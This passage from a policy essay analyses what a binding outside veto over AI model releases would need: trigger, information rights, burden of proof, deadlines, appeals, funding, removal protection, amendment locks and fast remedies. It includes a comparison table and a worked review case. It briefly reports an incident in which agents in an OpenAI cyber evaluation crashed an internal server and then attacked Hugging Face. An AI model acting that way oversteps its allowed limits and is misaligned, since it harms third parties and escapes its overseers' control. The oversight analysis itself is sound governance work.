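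Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics reviews without power let everyone pass the blame, put careful institutions at a disadvantage, and make a decision look responsible without changing it. In their appendix's toy model, the enforceable share of responsibility in a chain of *n* organisations is α<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, where α is the chance that each one coordinates. With their default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, that share is about 13%. Competition then reduces voluntary restraint to 15% of the maximum, so even a full ethics review prevents only about 2% of the harm (0.13 × 0.15). For a veto, they set enforceability to 100% and restraint to whatever level the veto imposes. The model therefore assumes that vetoes work, so it can't be evidence that they do. Sahoo and colleagues call for studies of real vetoes and warn that hostile actors could capture them.

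The proposal makes most sense when the people at risk form an identifiable group, such as migrants subject to biometric checks. It fits the invented case poorly, because an engineered disease could reach anyone and no community could speak for all its possible victims. Giving many groups a veto each would also block many sound releases. If ten groups each independently refused 5% of sound releases, together they would block about 40%.

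### When one country decides for others

The American shutdown of two Claude models in June also took them away from customers in countries that had no say in the decision. Similarly, if an American body approves a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, people in Kenya or Peru may die because of a decision by officials they could never vote out. Some theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

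In aviation, regulators in other countries are a partial check on the FAA. They generally rely on its certificates for American aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but they can still ground a plane themselves. The MAX crashed first in Indonesia and then in Ethiopia. China grounded it the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did, and European regulators later reviewed the plane themselves before letting it fly again.

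Foreign regulators could examine an American reviewer's evidence and block a model in their own markets, as they can with aircraft. The European Commission already has such a power. But banning a model protects a country less than banning an aircraft from its airspace, because people elsewhere could still misuse the model in ways that harm that country.

The reviewer in the developer's home country could at least count harm to foreigners as fully as harm to her fellow citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if an American reviewer considered only them, a wrong release in the earlier example that did 1,000 units of harm spread evenly across the world would count as about 40. The veto in that example broke even at 124, so if the losses from delay fell mostly on Americans, she would conclude that the veto wasn't worth having.

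## What a binding arrangement would have to contain

A law telling a reviewer to count harm to foreigners as fully as harm at home would achieve nothing if developers could avoid the review, wait it out or ignore the result. A veto needs about ten parts to prevent this. If any one is missing, either developers can escape the veto or it becomes too dangerous to keep.

### What starts a review

If a review starts only when a developer reports that its model has crossed a threshold, the developer can avoid it by reporting that the model hasn't. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company did not believe its models had reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk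 of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A veto that depended on Anthropic's own finding would not have been triggered.

The trigger should therefore be something the developer can't dispute, such as the computing power used in training or a score on the reviewer's own screening test. Under its June framework, Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, because dangerous models may come to need less computing power to train. Vague wording is risky. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which incidents companies must report.

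The veto also has to cover training and internal use. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If OpenAI had needed a reviewer's consent to restart the tests, the reviewer could have refused, but would have had to notice what the staff had missed.

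### What the reviewer needs in order to decide

A reviewer without a legal right to information depends on the developer's goodwill, which can affect what she writes. METR admitted that its need for good relationships with companies influenced its study of agents at four developers. It let companies leave quietly, rarely contested redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor important. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. Some contracts let developers stop evaluators from publishing confidential information, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Khan suggests that a regulator receive unredacted copies of developers' own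 public reports and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

The reviewer also needs a standard for its decisions. Without one, a developer can call any refusal arbitrary, and a court may agree. The standard has to establish which side loses when the evidence is unclear. For example, a judgment of "plausible", the word METR uses, is enough for a refusal only if the developer has the burden of proof.

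A deadline keeps the reviewer from blocking a model by never deciding. But if a missed deadline automatically permits release, developers have a reason to send evidence late. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The review period should also start only when the developer's submission is complete. The FDA, for example, can refuse an incomplete drug application within 60 days of receiving it.

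The arrangement must also include an appeal process. Without one, a single faulty test could keep a sound model off the market permanently, and an American court would be more likely to strike down the whole arrangement.

### Keeping the power in place

A body with a veto can be unable to use it if its funding isn't secure. OpenAI had promised the attorneys general that it would provide the resources its foundation needed. But its Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff.

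After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, and funded it mainly through compulsory fees on listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Protecting the accounting board's members from removal has been hard. The Supreme Court struck down part of their protection in 2010, and the SEC dismissed the chairman in 2021. A reviewer who can be dismissed by the developer may approve a model to keep her job.

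The last protection is a limit on amendments, because a developer that expects the reviewer to rule against it could otherwise change the rules first. Before its August risk report, Anthropic changed two thresholds, the scope of redactions, and the way it governs and reviews these reports, all without needing any outsider's consent. At a minimum, a change should not apply to a model already under review, and weakening a rule should require the reviewer's consent. How firmly a company can bind itself to these limits depends on Delaware law.

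### Making a refusal stick

The tenth part is a remedy that works within hours, because an order that takes a month to enforce would come far too late. Not For Private Gain reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions in one weekend, and that a week passed before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

A court can order a company to keep a promise, a remedy called *specific performance*. In July 2022 Twitter asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to make Elon Musk complete his purchase of the company. The court set a trial for October, which was fast by its standards, and Musk completed the deal before it began. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they usually weigh the harm an order would cause the developer, and only somebody with rights under the contract can ask for one.

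In a *consent decree*, a company settles a lawsuit by accepting terms that a judge enforces. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement put three software experts inside the company, with access to its source code and staff. This resembles court-enforced embedded evaluation, except that the government could not use the experts' findings as evidence in court. The settlement also came four years after the government sued. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end in such a decree.

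*Licence conditions* work much faster. When a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 of the planes the next day. It later barred Boeing from increasing production until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. But a regulator can only do this to a company that needs its permission to operate, and American AI developers don't need a licence.

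Some contracts let a third party enforce them. An American landowner can sign a conservation easement that forbids building on the land, and in many states the document can name an outside charity that may sue if the easement's holder doesn't. The easement also binds later owners. Ordinary contracts are weaker because the two parties can usually cancel an outsider's rights before the outsider relies on them. OpenAI's committee holds its approval right by contract, but Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for not explaining which decisions count as "safety and security".

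Suppliers can refuse to deal with a developer. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice. Parler went offline and returned a month later with another host. Large AI developers would be harder to cut off, since Google and Meta run their own data centres and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. Insurers have similar power where insurance is compulsory. Large oil tankers need proof of pollution insurance to enter most ports, although some ships that evade sanctions sail with doubtful policies.

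Finally, *a release procedure can require an outsider's authorization*. ICANN, which runs the internet's address system, can normally use the system's master signing key only if at least three of seven outside volunteers attend a signing ceremony. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed one of these ceremonies by several days. An AI developer could similarly set its servers to run only models that carry both its own digital signature and the reviewer's. The reviewer could then stop a model within hours by withdrawing her signature. The developer would still own the servers and could remove the check, but its engineers would have to do it deliberately and would probably leave evidence for a court.

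### How existing and proposed arrangements compare

The table treats the Hassabis body as already compulsory and Anthropic's June framework as law, with all its optional safeguards. Some of the scores are matters of judgement.

| Part | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee | Embedded evaluators | Hassabis's body | Anthropic's framework | EU powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger outside the developer's control | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
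| Covers training and internal use | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Right to information | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Standard and burden of proof | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Deadline and default rule | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Appeal | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secure funding | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
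| Protection from removal | Partly | Unclear | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| Lock against amendment | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Remedy within hours | No | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly | No |

The trust gets "partly" for internal use because it elects most of the directors, who control everything the company does. The embedded evaluators score badly because their agreements were not meant to be binding. OpenAI's committee is the only one of the six to have delayed a model, even though it has no appeal process or deadline. The European powers would be hard to remove but slow to stop a sale. Deadlines are the most neglected part, probably because most of these arrangements don't make a release wait for approval.

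### One model under a 21-day charter

Suppose the developer in the invented biological-weapons case had signed a charter before testing began. Under the charter, a model counts as over the threshold unless the developer shows that it raises novices' scores on a laboratory-planning exercise by less than 15 percentage points. The reviewer has a broad veto: she decides both whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the developer may release it. She has 21 days from receiving a complete file, plus one seven-day extension. If she still hasn't decided by then, the developer may release the model with the stronger safeguards. The developer files two weeks before its planned launch, but the logs of three test runs are missing. They arrive two days later, so the 21 days begin then.

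- *Day 1.* The reviewer receives the model with its safeguards off. In the developer's trial, novices scored 34% with the model and 31% with a search engine, a gain of 3 points.
- *Day 6.* She has repeated the exercise with better prompts, and novices score 52%, a gain of 21 points.
- *Day 8.* The developer objects that an expert wrote her prompts and that novices couldn't have done so. She accepts this, and they agree on a rerun using only prompts from public guides.
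- *Day 15.* The rerun gives a gain of 17 points, with a margin of error of 6. The true gain could be anywhere from 11 to 23, so the developer hasn't shown that it is below 15. She finds that the model has crossed the threshold. If she had carried the burden of proof, she would have lost on the same figures.
- *Day 17.* The stronger safeguards need three more weeks. The developer proposes a partial release to business customers for programming, with an older model answering any biology questions.
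- *Day 20.* After testing this version, she signs it for businesses but refuses a general release. She publishes both decisions and her general reasons.
- *Day 21.* The developer appeals to a panel made up of a retired judge, a biologist and a security engineer. The refusal stands in the meantime.
- *Day 26.* The panel upholds the threshold finding. But it decides that she had no good reason to exclude individual programmers who had proved their identity, and lets them use the restricted version.
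- *Day 38.* The stronger safeguards are ready. She attacks them for three days, finds that they meet the charter's standard, and signs the general release on day 41.

The general release comes about four weeks later than the developer planned. Most of that delay came from building safeguards that the developer's own framework would have required if the first trial had been better.

### Where a narrow veto would differ

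If the veto had covered only threshold findings, the reviewer's power would have ended on day 15, apart from defending her finding on appeal. The developer could have started the partial release on day 17, included individual programmers in it from the start, and made the general release on day 38 without waiting for her to attack the safeguards.

This would have been harmless here because the safeguards worked. If they had failed against one attack in five, a reviewer with a broad veto could have stopped the release. Under a narrow veto, the developer would have decided whether that failure rate was acceptable, unless its framework set a limit. A narrow veto is therefore only as strong as the safeguards the framework prescribes, so the lock against amendment has to cover those safeguards as well as the threshold.

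But without blocking a release, a narrow veto that covers threshold findings can also make a developer show that its safeguards are in place. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's July models was low, so it would have had little reason to veto their release. If it had held power over threshold findings, with the burden of proof on Anthropic, it could still have declared the early-warning threshold crossed. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time that threshold is crossed, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. METR's finding could have obliged the company to show that it had already done both, while customers went on using the models.
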